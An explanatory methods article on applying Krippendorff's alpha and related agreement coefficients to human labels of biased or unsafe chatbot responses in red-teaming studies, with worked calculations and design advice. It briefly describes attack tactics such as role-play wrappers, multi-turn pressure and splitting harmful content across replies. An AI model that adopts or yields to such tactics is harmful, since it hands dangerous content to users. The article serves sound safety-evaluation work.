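# Krippendorff's alpha and agreement among human red-teamers: what it says about reported rates of biased and unsafe model responses

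## What the red-team panel judges and why raw agreement misleads

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much people who label the same material agree beyond what chance would produce. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, developed it for content analysis, in which trained readers sort newspaper articles, broadcasts or speeches into categories so that researchers can count them. The same need to measure agreement now arises in the safety testing of AI chatbots, where panels of people read a model's responses and decide whether they are biased or unsafe.

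In this kind of testing, called red-teaming, a person (the red-teamer) tries to draw bad behaviour from a model, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a role-play or by pressing over several turns for a generalisation about an ethnic group. A rater, who may be the red-teamer or someone else, then labels the response. A response that breaks the written policy on bias or safety is a violation, and the violation rate is the share of responses that raters label as violations. Researchers more often call this the attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour.

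As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, much red-teaming works as an existence proof. A single transcript in which a model gives out a singer's home address shows that this can happen, however rarely, and no percentage is needed. Agreement among raters becomes pressing once somebody publishes a rate of biased or unsafe responses and compares it with another rate.

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) describes one such exercise at the data-labelling company Appen. Twenty-six red-teamers wrote 726 prompts aimed at illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, half of them text only and half with an image, and sent each prompt to four commercial models. Seventeen annotators then scored the 2,904 responses for harm, from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). They did not know which model had written each response and did not rate responses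 to their own prompts. They produced 47,408 ratings, about sixteen per response. These ratings were used to calculate an attack success rate for each model, including roughly 62% for Pixtral 12B, from the French company Mistral, and 11% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5.

These percentages depend as much on the labels, and on the rule that turns labels into a count, as on the models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports a rate below 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 from the same 47,408 ratings. The earlier rate was probably a share of individual ratings, because in the paper's counts about 10.7% of the ratings for that model were above the bottom of the scale, which matches the earlier figure. The later rate is meant to reflect whether the model produced harmful content on a given prompt, so some rule must first have combined the sixteen or so ratings of each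 response into one verdict.

Reported rates also depend on how much testing a team does. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so a team that counts its best attempt will report a far higher rate than a team that counts its first. The Tech Coalition warns in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that a higher number of harmful outputs may only mean that a company has widened its testing.

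Verdicts vary even when the responses are the same. In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two models and got success rates between 1.9% and 7.7%. Part of the problem is that few red-teaming papers define harmfulness themselves. Of the 76 they reviewed, five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Even with a written criterion, human raters can still find responses hard to judge. The author who labelled the responses by hand found that a rater with programming experience can judge whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

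### True rate, reported rate and the rater's errors

A label, then, is a measurement, and like other measurements it carries error. Let p be the true rate, the share of responses that raters would label as violations if they applied the written policy without error. Let q be the reported rate, the share that they do label as violations. Two probabilities connect p and q. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that a rater flags a response that is truly a violation, and specificity (Sp) is the probability that a rater passes a response that is truly not one. Together they divide all the responses into four groups:

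| | Truly a violation | Truly not a violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater flags it** | Se × p | (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) |
| **Rater passes it** | (1 − Se) × p | Sp × (1 − p) |

The reported rate is the sum of the top row:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the same equation with the true positive rate in place of Se and the false positive rate in place of 1 − Sp. (They write the true rate as α, which has nothing to do with Krippendorff's alpha.)

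Youden's index, J = Se + Sp − 1, measures how well a rater distinguishes violations from non-violations. A perfect rater has J = 1. A rater who flags 5% of responses at random catches 5% of violations and passes 95% of non-violations, so J = 0.05 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.

If the human labels in Wan and colleagues are treated as the truth, 48 of the 1,040 responses were successful attacks, so p is 4.6%. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 3 of the 48 and wrongly flagged 20 of the other 992, which gives Se = 0.94, Sp = 0.98, J = 0.92 and a reported rate of 6.3%. OpenAI's Moderation tool missed 35 and wrongly flagged 45, which gives Se = 0.27, Sp = 0.95, J = 0.23 and a reported rate of 5.6%. OpenAI's tool was a much worse judge, but its reported rate was closer to the true rate because its misses and false alarms partly cancelled out, so a plausible violation rate is poor evidence that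 the labels behind it are accurate.

### What "true" can mean when the label is contested

All this assumes that there is a fact about whether each response is a violation. The assumption is harmless for some violations, such as a chemical recipe, because a chemist can say whether the recipe would work. The assumption is harder to defend for bias. Chouldechova and colleagues place stereotyping and hate speech among what earlier writers on red-teaming called dissentive risks, whose outcomes are complex or contested. They argue that without a precise definition, one cannot meaningfully speak of a judge's accuracy.

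Suppose a user asks for a story about a nurse and an engineer, and the model makes the nurse a woman and the engineer a man. If the policy only forbids "reinforcing stereotypes", two careful raters may disagree about whether this is a violation without either having made a mistake, and p has no definite value for cases like this one. A policy that accepts one such story, but not the same casting in nine stories out of ten, would settle the question. It would also change the unit, the thing that gets one label, from a story to a set of stories.

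"True" is therefore most workable when defined relative to a policy. Where a regulation or company rule governs the behaviour, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest treating the true label as an expert's ruling on whether the response violates it. A different rule can give a different p for the same responses. Under Wan and colleagues' guideline, a response to a request about weapons or hacking counts as harmful if it supplies steps, even steps that would not work, whereas fake news counts only if it could plausibly do harm. Another team could reasonably require that the steps work. Careful labelling under a policy cannot show whether the policy captures what people ought to mean by bias.

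### Reliability and validity

A red team seldom has an expert ruling on every response, so it usually cannot compute Se or Sp directly. It can instead ask several people to label the same responses and see whether they agree. This tests reliability, which is whether other raters would give the same label, but not validity, which is whether the label is right.

In their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a prerequisite for validity, because when raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the material. But agreement does not establish validity, because two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which a response counts as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Raters would agree on nearly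 every response, but their labels would not measure safety.

Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, divides reliability into three kinds according to the errors that each can detect:

- **Stability** concerns one rater over time. A red-teamer who labels fifty responses in March and the same fifty in April, and gives different answers, is unstable.
- **Reproducibility**, which he also calls replicability, concerns different raters who work separately from the same written instructions. It picks up each person's own wavering as well as differences in how people read the policy or the response.
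- **Accuracy** concerns the match between the labels and a trusted standard, such as rulings from experts who examined each case at length. It is the only kind that can expose an error common to all the raters.

Evidence of reproducibility is stronger than evidence of stability but weaker than evidence of accuracy. Krippendorff still recommends measuring reproducibility, because trusted standards for judging accuracy are rare, and anyone who had one for all the data would not need coders. The same argument applies to red-teaming, although a panel can often get expert rulings on a small sample. The hand labels in Wan and colleagues come from a single annotator, so their reproducibility is untested, and the paper therefore treats them as one explicit reference rather than as ground truth.

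### Why percent agreement fails

Content analysts faced this problem decades before anyone red-teamed a chatbot. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* explains that texts and images cannot be measured physically, so analysts need human coders, who make errors that mechanical instruments do not. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) ask whether the data reflect the material or the idiosyncrasies of the people who coded it.

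Percent agreement is the share of units that two raters label the same way. It is easy to compute and explain, but it can be badly misleading when one label is much more common than the other, as "safe" usually is.

Two raters who each flag 5% of responses at random, without reading them, would agree on 90.5% of responses: both pass a given response with probability 0.95² = 0.9025, and both flag it with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. They would also report the same violation rate, 5%. Yet out of 1,000 responses, they would both flag only two or three, by chance. Artstein and Poesio use the same proportions to show that an observed agreement of 90% can be lower than the agreement expected by chance.

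Raw agreement can mislead even when the labels are not skewed. Two raters who choose at random between two equally likely categories agree half the time, and with three categories they agree a third of the time, so a scheme with fewer categories scores higher by chance alone. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching page from the University of York, describes two observers whose ratings were unrelated but who agreed on 68% of cases, compared with 80% for another pair. Zero agreement is not a useful reference point either. Hayes and Krippendorff remark that it could hardly arise unless the observers worked together to disagree on every case.

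### Correcting for chance

The remedy is to ask how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved. Let Ao be the observed agreement and Ae the agreement that one would expect if the labels had no connection with the responses. The room above chance is 1 − Ae, and the raters have covered Ao − Ae of it:

chance-corrected agreement = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two raters who flag at random score (0.905 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0. If two raters with the same 5% flagging rate agree on 97% of responses, they score 0.065 / 0.095, or about 0.68. At 90% agreement, they score slightly below zero.

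The formula can also be written in terms of disagreement, as 1 − Do/De, where Do = 1 − Ao and De = 1 − Ae. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives this as the general form of alpha. The pair with 97% agreement disagree on 3% of responses, while chance would produce 9.5% disagreement, so the result is again 1 − 0.03/0.095 ≈ 0.68. For two labels, both forms are equally suitable. Disagreement is more useful when labels have an order, because a 1 against a 5 on a harm scale is a worse mismatch than a 1 against a 2.

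The coefficients in this family differ mainly in how they estimate the agreement expected by chance. Scott (1955), in *Reliability of Content Analysis*, estimated it from both raters' pooled labels. Jacob Cohen (1960) used each rater's labels separately and called the resulting coefficient kappa. In 1970 Krippendorff argued that several apparently unrelated coefficients belonged to one family. His alpha accepts any number of raters, ordered as well as unordered labels, and units that some raters skipped, which is why Hayes and Krippendorff proposed it as the standard. They had reason to want one, since a 1988 review had compared 43 measures for unordered categories alone.

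Correcting for chance can reverse which of two behaviours raters seem to agree on more. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), three people judged whether a chatbot's message showed each of several humanlike behaviours. They agreed 95.57% of the time on whether the chatbot referred explicitly to a relationship between itself and the user, and 87.45% of the time on whether it claimed a personal history. Alpha was 0.101 for the first behaviour and 0.616 for the second. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 95% agreement on the first, which was rare, and about 67% on the second.

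Red-team ratings show a similar reversal. The annotators in Ford and colleagues gave identical harm scores 71% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 67% of the time for Alibaba's Qwen Omni, yet alpha was 0.36 for Claude and 0.91 for Qwen. About 81% of the ratings for Claude were at the bottom of the scale, which left little variation for the raters to agree about. It is disputed whether such a low alpha is fair to raters who mostly rated harmless responses as harmless. Gwet's AC2, an alternative coefficient reported in the same paper, is higher for Claude, at 0.96 against 0.87 for Qwen.

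## Setting up the labelling so that agreement can be measured

Content analysts call the raw material for these coefficients reliability data: units that two or more raters have labelled separately. Hayes and Krippendorff set the following conditions for it:

- The units are independent of each other.
- All raters follow the same instructions.
- The raters work separately.
- The units are a random sample, or close to one, of the material whose reliability is in question.
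- The raters are of a kind that another team could find elsewhere.

Data that break all of these conditions can still produce a high coefficient, so a team has to meet them when it plans the labelling.

### The unit

A red-teamer's chat with a model may run to ten turns, and the team can label one response, every response or the whole conversation. Most red-teaming avoids this choice by using one prompt and one response. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, 19 of whom worked on single turns.

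Labels on whole conversations can mix up the user's behaviour with the model's. The twelve annotators of *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, labelled whole dialogues, so "unsafe" could mean that the user had made an unsafe request and the model had refused it. *Aegis2.0* then needed a jury of AI models to identify the harmful responses. Red-teamers' prompts are unsafe almost by design, so the instructions should ask annotators to label only the model's responses.

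Another option is to label only the last response and let the rater read the earlier turns for context. A sample question in *SimBench* (2025) shows that raters did this for DICES-990, a set of 990 adversarial conversations. The three experts in *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) did the same and gave identical labels to 91 of 100 conversations. But raters using this method could miss an attack that spreads harmful content over several replies, for example by getting the ingredients in one and the quantities in the next.

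The same raters can also agree more or less depending on the unit. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), experts labelled single comments, and a thread counted as targeting someone if at least one of its comments did. The experts agreed more about threads than about comments. Two raters who flag different comments in one thread disagree about both comments but agree about the thread. Longer units do not always raise agreement. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, raters agreed slightly less on multi-turn conversations than on single exchanges, probably because it was unclear at which turn the risk emerged.

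Labelling every turn produces the most data, but the turns of one chat are not independent units. If two raters disagree about whether a certain role-play breaks the policy, they will probably disagree again on each turn that continues it. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to the evaluation of language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

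Here n is the average number of turns per chat and ρ is the correlation between turns of the same chat. For agreement, ρ measures how strongly disagreement on one turn is correlated with disagreement on the others. Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent units. Suppose a panel labels 100 chats of ten turns each. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the 1,000 turns carry as much information as about 180 independent units. If ρ is 1, they carry only as much as 100. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a standard error that adjusts for this clustering, whether the turns in a chat are independent, perfectly correlated or somewhere in between.

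A team can avoid the problem by drawing one response at random from each chat, or by giving the model's side of each chat a single label. If it needs a label on every turn, it should record which chat each turn came from and treat the chats as clusters when it calculates uncertainty.

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose a narrow unit of labelling for AI agents that operate a smartphone. They isolated 700 moments at which the agent's next action decides whether the session stays safe. In one, the user has asked for a song and the screen shows a payment request for a subscription. The rater sees the user's instruction and the recent history but labels only the next action. Several agents face the same moment, so their outputs are related, and the confidence intervals allow for this by resampling whole cases.

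### The variables

"Biased" and "unsafe" each need their own column. Krippendorff asks for variables that are logically or conceptually independent, with mutually exclusive codes within each variable. In a single column, the codes "biased", "unsafe" and "acceptable" would not be mutually exclusive, because a response can insult a nationality and also explain how to hurt its members.

A single column for "biased or unsafe" can also record agreement when raters flag a response for different reasons. If one rater flags it for a stereotype and another for dangerous advice, the column counts them as agreeing, but two separate yes/no columns would record two disagreements. Each column then gets its own coefficient, so poor agreement on "biased" is visible even when agreement on "unsafe" is good.

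The raters in *DICES Dataset* (2023) answered 16 or 24 questions about each conversation, grouped under headings that included harmful content, unfair bias and policy violations. A conversation counted as safe overall only if every answer was "no". Under this rule, a rater who wrongly answers "yes" 1% of the time, independently on each of 16 questions, will flag about 15% of safe conversations. A team that publishes a combined rate therefore needs an agreement coefficient for the combined verdict as well as for the separate questions.

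The codes also have to cover responses that are harmless only because the model failed. Tang and colleagues used three codes, for safe action, unsafe action and no useful action. AutoGLM 9B, one of the eight agents they tested, took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10.4%, so a yes/no label for "unsafe" would make the two look alike. But Gemini took the safe action in 62.0% of cases, while AutoGLM did so in only 19.0% and did nothing useful in the remaining 71.5%. A panel labelling chat responses can record the same distinction in an extra column for refusals and unusable answers.

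#### A yes/no label or a severity scale

A severity scale records more than a yes/no label, but a violation rate still needs a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can change the rate severalfold. Wan and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o score responses for harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successful attacks gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. The 4.6% matched the rate from the human labels only because 16 misses and 16 false alarms cancelled out. On another scale, from 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% whatever the cutoff, because most scores were near 0 or 10.

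Raters can give similar scores and still reach different verdicts. With a cutoff at 3, two raters who score the same response 2 and 3 reach opposite verdicts. A team that uses a scale should fix the cutoff before labelling begins and calculate agreement for both the scores and the resulting verdicts.

#### "Cannot judge"

Raters sometimes lack the knowledge to decide, and if they are forced to guess, the guess looks like any other label. In *DICES Dataset*, 6% of 36,400 overall ratings were "unsure" and 33% were unsafe. The unsafe share rises to 39% if the unsure ratings are counted as unsafe.

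The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, warns in its guidance on diagnostic tests that discarding equivocal results will probably bias the estimates. It gives the option of reporting the results twice, once with the equivocal cases counted as positive and once as negative. Discarding them is also likely to inflate the agreement coefficient, because it removes the hardest responses from the calculation.

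Tang and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by asking raters to give every output one of the three codes and providing a separate flag for ambiguity. The team can then calculate agreement on all the outputs and still see where the raters were guessing.

### The written criterion

Raters need common written instructions, but few of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed define harmfulness themselves. Twenty-three took a definition from earlier work, and 18 left it to the AI model that did the judging. A few papers did more than one of these. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues likewise found in interviews that people who reused a dataset usually inherited its definition of harm and rarely questioned it.

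The eight automated evaluators that Wan and colleagues compared show what this can do to a published result. According to the human labels, attacks succeeded on 4.2% of responses from Meta's Llama 2 and 5.0% of those from Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily produce. The evaluators disagreed about which model was weaker:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
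| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the annotator found for Llama 3, and 14 of those were responses to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator passed, and 32 of them contained refusal phrases. Most of these were replies to requests about bombs or weapons. Wan and colleagues attribute some disagreements between evaluators to different criteria and others to error, such as flagging a refusal because it mentions a bomb.

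All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, passing 918 and flagging 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 violations in the human labels. The choice of evaluator therefore affected the verdict on only about a tenth of the responses, but on most of the violations.

Much of the difficulty comes from combining two questions: whether the model did what the request asked, and whether its output could cause harm. One model in the study agreed to a request for bomb-making instructions and then supplied a recipe for sauce. Another answered a request for fake news with a story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged the story for violence, while two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues' own guideline weights the two questions differently depending on how severe the request is. A team could also record the answers in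 separate columns, which would show whether its raters disagree about compliance or about harm.

Interviewees in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study described several other cases that a criterion has to address. Some responses open with a refusal but then supply the harmful content. Others answer a dangerous request with fictional or wrong instructions. Two interviewees could not decide whether reproducing a pop song's lyrics violated copyright, and one was unsure about prompts on smoking cannabis because the law at home differed from that where the research took place. If the instructions don't cover such cases, each rater will make up their own rule.

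Wan and colleagues sensibly fixed their criterion before labelling the responses they report. The first author labelled 520 responses from an earlier run as a pilot, wrote the criterion from that experience, and then labelled the 1,040 responses in the results, which exclude the pilot. But nobody else applied the criterion, so nobody knows how much of the labelling depended on the written text and how much on what the first author remembered from the pilot. Krippendorff's condition is that coders should work from identical written instructions "and only these". A second rater who had taken no part in the pilot would have tested whether the written criterion was enough.

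Agreement scores collected while the criterion is still being drafted should not be included in the reported coefficient. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), three security experts scored material on web attacks. In their first blind round, agreement on one scale ranged from 0.22 to 0.41 (weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses). After they calibrated their judgments against each other, agreement was 0.93 to 0.97. The study treats the later values only as a sign of convergence and bases its main claim on a fourth expert's check of all 200 entries. Similarly, a red-team panel should finish revising the criterion before measuring agreement on new responses.

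### Which responses receive two labels

Labelling every response twice is expensive, so most teams will have a second rater label only a subset. This subset should be a random sample of all the responses, including the many that look harmless. Selecting the responses that the first rater flagged distorts both the agreement coefficient and the violation rate.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are violations. Two raters each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and their errors are unrelated. The first rater flags 59 responses, of which 40 are violations and 19 are harmless. If the second rater reads only those 59, about 32 stay flagged, nearly all of them correctly. The reported rate falls from 5.9% to 3.2%, although the true rate is 5%. Re-reading only the flagged responses can remove false alarms, but the ten violations that the first rater missed stay uncounted.

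Alpha is affected even more, dropping from about 0.52 when both raters label all 1,000 responses to about −0.3 on the 59 flagged responses alone. The raters are equally skilled in both cases, but the first rater labelled every response in the flagged subset a "violation", so the two sets of labels cannot vary together.

Sending only the disputed responses to an expert is a subtler mistake. The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and advises against using its results to estimate a test's accuracy, because it assumes that two agreeing results are both right. In the example above, if the expert ruled correctly on the 53 or so disputed responses, the rate would be only slightly off, at about 4.8%, because unrelated errors seldom coincide. But if neither rater recognises a coded slur, both will pass every response that contains it, and the expert will never see those responses.

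The FDA therefore advises also applying a trusted standard to at least some of the cases on which the first two results agree. In the example, both raters pass about 914 responses. If the expert read 100 of these at random and found two violations, we would expect about 18 among all 914.

Leaving out the hardest cases raises measured agreement. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) reports 97.06% consistency among three AI models that labelled 150 samples as safe, potentially harmful or harmful, but this figure excludes any sample on which all three chose different labels. The same omission would also raise the measured agreement of a human panel.

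A random sample doesn't have to be large or complicated. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), sixteen volunteers scored how thoroughly AI developers and outside researchers report on social impacts. Two people independently scored a random sample of 250 items from one part of the data, and their alpha was 0.83. In the other part, they scored seven categories for each of 20 randomly chosen models, and their alpha was 0.75. Those 140 scores are grouped by model, so they carry less information than scores for 140 unrelated items would.

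When violations are rare, a random sample may contain very few. If the true rate is 5%, a sample of 200 responses will include about ten. A team can add responses it expects to be difficult, provided it reports them separately. Tang and colleagues did this with 158 representative outputs and 40 borderline ones. Their two raters agreed on 86.1% of the representative outputs and 85.0% of the borderline ones, with kappas of 0.78 and 0.75. With only 40 borderline outputs, the 95% interval for the second kappa runs from 0.57 to 0.91, so the similar kappas are weak evidence that borderline cases were no harder.

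A team that publishes a separate rate for each model also needs enough doubly labelled responses from each one to measure agreement model by model. Van Doren and Ford report an alpha of about 0.80 across their four models but notably lower agreement for Claude Sonnet 3.5, so the overall figure doesn't show that the labels behind Claude's rate are reliable.

### Who labels, and what they can see

The person who wrote an attack is a poor choice to judge whether it worked. A red-teamer knows what the prompt was meant to achieve, may read that intention into a vague response, and may want the attack to succeed. Krippendorff lists several things that inflate agreement, including a vested interest in the outcome, undocumented training, and close acquaintance or discussion between coders. He also warns that two coders may not be enough to represent everyone who will rely on the data. Whether the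 raters should be specialists depends on the type of violation, but the team should describe the raters' qualifications and training well enough for someone else to recruit a similar panel.

The labelling protocol in Tang and colleagues is a good model for a red team. Their two raters were product-operations professionals from the internet industry who knew mobile apps well, which is a description another team could recruit from. Each rater worked alone and saw the user's instruction, the interaction history, the screenshot, the written safety rules and the agent's output. The raters did not see:

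- which model had produced the output;
- the reference labels;
- the automated scores;
- the other rater's judgments.

Each of these could have led the two raters to the same answer for reasons unrelated to the output. Two raters who know that a response came from a model with a good reputation may both judge it more leniently. For chat responses, hiding the model's identity may also require removing any sentence in which the model names itself. Raters should still see the conversation, since OpenAI's moderation tool scored responses without the request and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

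Tang and colleagues calculated kappa from the two raters' original labels, before a third expert settled the uncertain cases. Adjudication leaves one final label per output, and agreement can't be measured from a single label. A team should therefore keep every original label, even after replacing some of them in the data used to calculate the published rate. In earlier checks, done while the test set was being built, reviewers could see the initial label, so Tang and colleagues describe those checks as quality control rather than independent verification.

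The Appen exercise that Van Doren and Ford describe was larger and closer to ordinary red-teaming. It meets some of Hayes and Krippendorff's conditions better than others:

| Condition | The exercise in Van Doren and Ford |
|---|---|
| Independent units | Not met. Each text-and-image prompt had a text-only twin, and both went to four models, so the 2,904 responses form 363 groups of eight. |
| Common instructions | Partly met. All annotators used one five-point scale, but its short descriptions, such as "noticeable harm", leave much to judgment. |
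| Separate work | Met on the paper's account. Annotators rated independently, without knowing the model or whether the prompt included an image. |
| Random sample | More than met. Several annotators rated every response. |
| Raters found elsewhere | Hard to tell. The paper calls the 17 annotators "trained" but its account of the method does not describe the training. |

The ban on rating responses to one's own prompts suggests that some people both wrote attacks and rated the responses to their colleagues' attacks. That is better than rating responses to their own, but some of the ratings would still come from people with a shared interest in finding failures. Van Doren and Ford's statistical comparison of the models allows for responses to the same prompt being related, but alpha treats all 2,904 responses as separate units, so an ordinary confidence interval around their 0.80 would probably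 be too narrow.

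## Calculating Krippendorff's alpha step by step

In the formula α = 1 − Do/De, Do is the observed disagreement between labels that different raters gave to the same response. De is the expected disagreement between any two labels in the data, regardless of which responses they belong to. An alpha of 0.5 therefore means that raters disagree half as often as they would if all the labels were shuffled among the responses.

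### A red-team example with ten responses

Suppose a team labels ten chatbot responses, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Three raters label the first seven responses, and only two label the last three. The labels are:

000, 000, 000, 000, 001, 011, 111, 11, 00, 01

The calculation starts by pairing the labels within each response. Krippendorff counts every pair in both orders, so the labels 0, 0 and 1 make six pairs: two of 0 with 0, two of 0 with 1, and two of 1 with 0. A response with m labels has m(m − 1) such pairs, and each pair gets a weight of 1/(m − 1). With three labels the weight is one half, so this response adds 1 to the count for each of the three kinds of pair.

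With these weights, the pairs from a response add up to m, so each label counts once. Without them, responses with many raters would have too much influence on alpha. A response with 17 raters has 272 ordered pairs and a response with two raters has 2, which is 136 times as many pairs from only 8.5 times as many labels.

The weighted counts for the ten responses are:

| Response | Labels | 0 with 0 | 0 with 1 | 1 with 0 | 1 with 1 | Total |
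|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, each | 000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 00 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **All ten** | | **15** | **3** | **3** | **6** | **27** |

Krippendorff arranges the bottom row as a square table, the coincidence matrix:

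| | 0 | 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| **1** | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| **Total** | 18 | 9 | 27 |

In the coincidence matrix, matches lie on the diagonal and mismatches off it. The totals are the numbers of zeros and ones the panel gave. The matrix counts labels without recording who gave them, so it works for any number of raters. An ordinary cross-tabulation of two raters looks similar, but it counts responses, with one rater in the rows and the other in the columns.

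The observed disagreement is the share of the total that lies off the diagonal:

Do = (3 + 3)/27 = 0.222

Pairwise agreement is therefore 78%. For the expected disagreement, imagine putting all 27 labels in a bag and drawing two, without returning the first. The chance of drawing a 0 and then a 1 is 18/27 × 9/26, and the chance of drawing them in the other order is the same:

De = 2 × 18 × 9/(27 × 26) = 0.462

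Alpha is 1 − 0.222/0.462, or 0.52. Chance alone would produce 54% agreement, so the raters' agreement is about halfway between 54% and 100%.

With only two possible labels, the whole calculation shortens to one line. Here n is the number of labels, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of zeros and ones, and o₀₁ is the off-diagonal count:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × o₀₁/(n₀ × n₁) = 1 − 26 × 3/(18 × 9) = 0.52

*RedactionBench* (2026), which measures agreement about what to redact in documents, uses an equivalent formula that is easy to compute in a spreadsheet. For each unit, the formula multiplies the number of zeros by the number of ones, doubles the result and divides by m − 1. Responses 5, 6 and 10 each give 2 and the others give 0, so the sum is 6. Dividing by 27 gives the same Do as before.

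### The pool of labels behind the expected disagreement

The 26 in the formula is the small-sample term, n − 1, used because a label never forms a pair with itself and the second draw therefore comes from the remaining 26 labels. With 27 instead, alpha would be exactly 0.50. With ten times as many labels in the same proportions, alpha would be 0.502, so the term hardly matters in a large exercise, though it can matter a great deal in a pilot. In Krippendorff's simplest example, two observers agree on six of ten items and alpha is 0.095, half of which comes from the n − 1 term.

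The choice of responses to pool has a larger effect. In Van Doren and Ford, alpha is 0.818 for GPT-4o, 0.794 for Qwen VL Plus, 0.689 for Pixtral 12B and 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. These average 0.709, well below the overall alpha of 0.799, probably because pooling combines labels for a mostly harmless model's responses with labels for those of more harmful models, which raises the expected disagreement. Raters can raise a pooled alpha just by telling a weak model's responses from a strong model's.

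### Missing labels

A response with only one label forms no pairs, so Krippendorff drops it from both the pool and the observed disagreement. If the team in the example had an eleventh response with a single "unsafe" label, the pool would still contain nine ones.

His standard worked example has four observers, twelve units and five possible values. Seven of the 48 possible labels are missing. Written in the same way as the red-team labels, units 1 to 12 are:

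111, 2232, 3333, 3333, 2222, 1234, 4444, 1121, 2222, 555, 11, 3

Unit 12 has only one label, so it drops out, which leaves 40 labels. The observers disagree only on units 2, 6 and 8. After weighting, these disagreements add up to 4 on one side of the diagonal. The chance term is the sum of the products of the counts for each pair of different values (9 ones by 13 twos, and so on), which is 608. Alpha is then 1 − 39 × 4/608 = 0.743.

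Other coefficients handle missing labels differently. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, gets 0.761 for Fleiss' kappa on the same data. That calculation weights all units with at least two labels equally when computing observed agreement, and includes the single label on unit 12 when estimating chance agreement.

The four observers gave unit 6 four different values, which accounts for much of the disagreement in the example. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, found that alpha rises to 0.857 without it. Recalculating alpha with each response left out in turn is a quick way to find the responses that the written policy handles worst. The published coefficient should still include those responses.

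An empty cell must mean that nobody asked the rater for a label. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), which applies alpha to image annotation, treats an unmarked car as missing data rather than a disagreement if the rater never had the task of marking cars. Missing and negative labels are just as easy to confuse in chat data, because many labelling tools store "no violation" as a blank. If the team with ten responses exported its three missing labels as zeros, the labels for the last three responses would be 110, 000 and 010, and alpha would fall from 0.52 to 0.39.

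Alpha also does not account for why a label is missing. If raters skip the responses they find hard, the remaining labels will show more agreement than the full set would have. Assigning responses to raters at random avoids this, as long as the raters label everything they receive.

### Zero, negative and undefined values

When alpha is zero, raters may be guessing, or they may be unable to distinguish the responses under the policy. A negative alpha means that raters disagree more than they would by chance. Krippendorff gives two causes, sampling error and systematic disagreement. A value slightly below zero in a small sample is usually due to sampling error. A strongly negative value suggests a mistake in the data, such as one rater using 1 for "safe", or a biased selection of responses. Two raters who gave opposite labels to each of ten responses would have an alpha of −0.9.

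Alpha is undefined when every label is the same. If two raters pass all 200 responses in a sample, Do and De are both zero, so Do/De is 0/0. *ReCal error log entry #1* (2008), written for the ReCal reliability calculator, originally gave alpha as 1 in this case, but an update corrected the mistake. Software packages still differ. NLTK, a Python toolkit for processing language, returns 1, as Lippincott's *Source code for nltk.metrics.agreement* shows.

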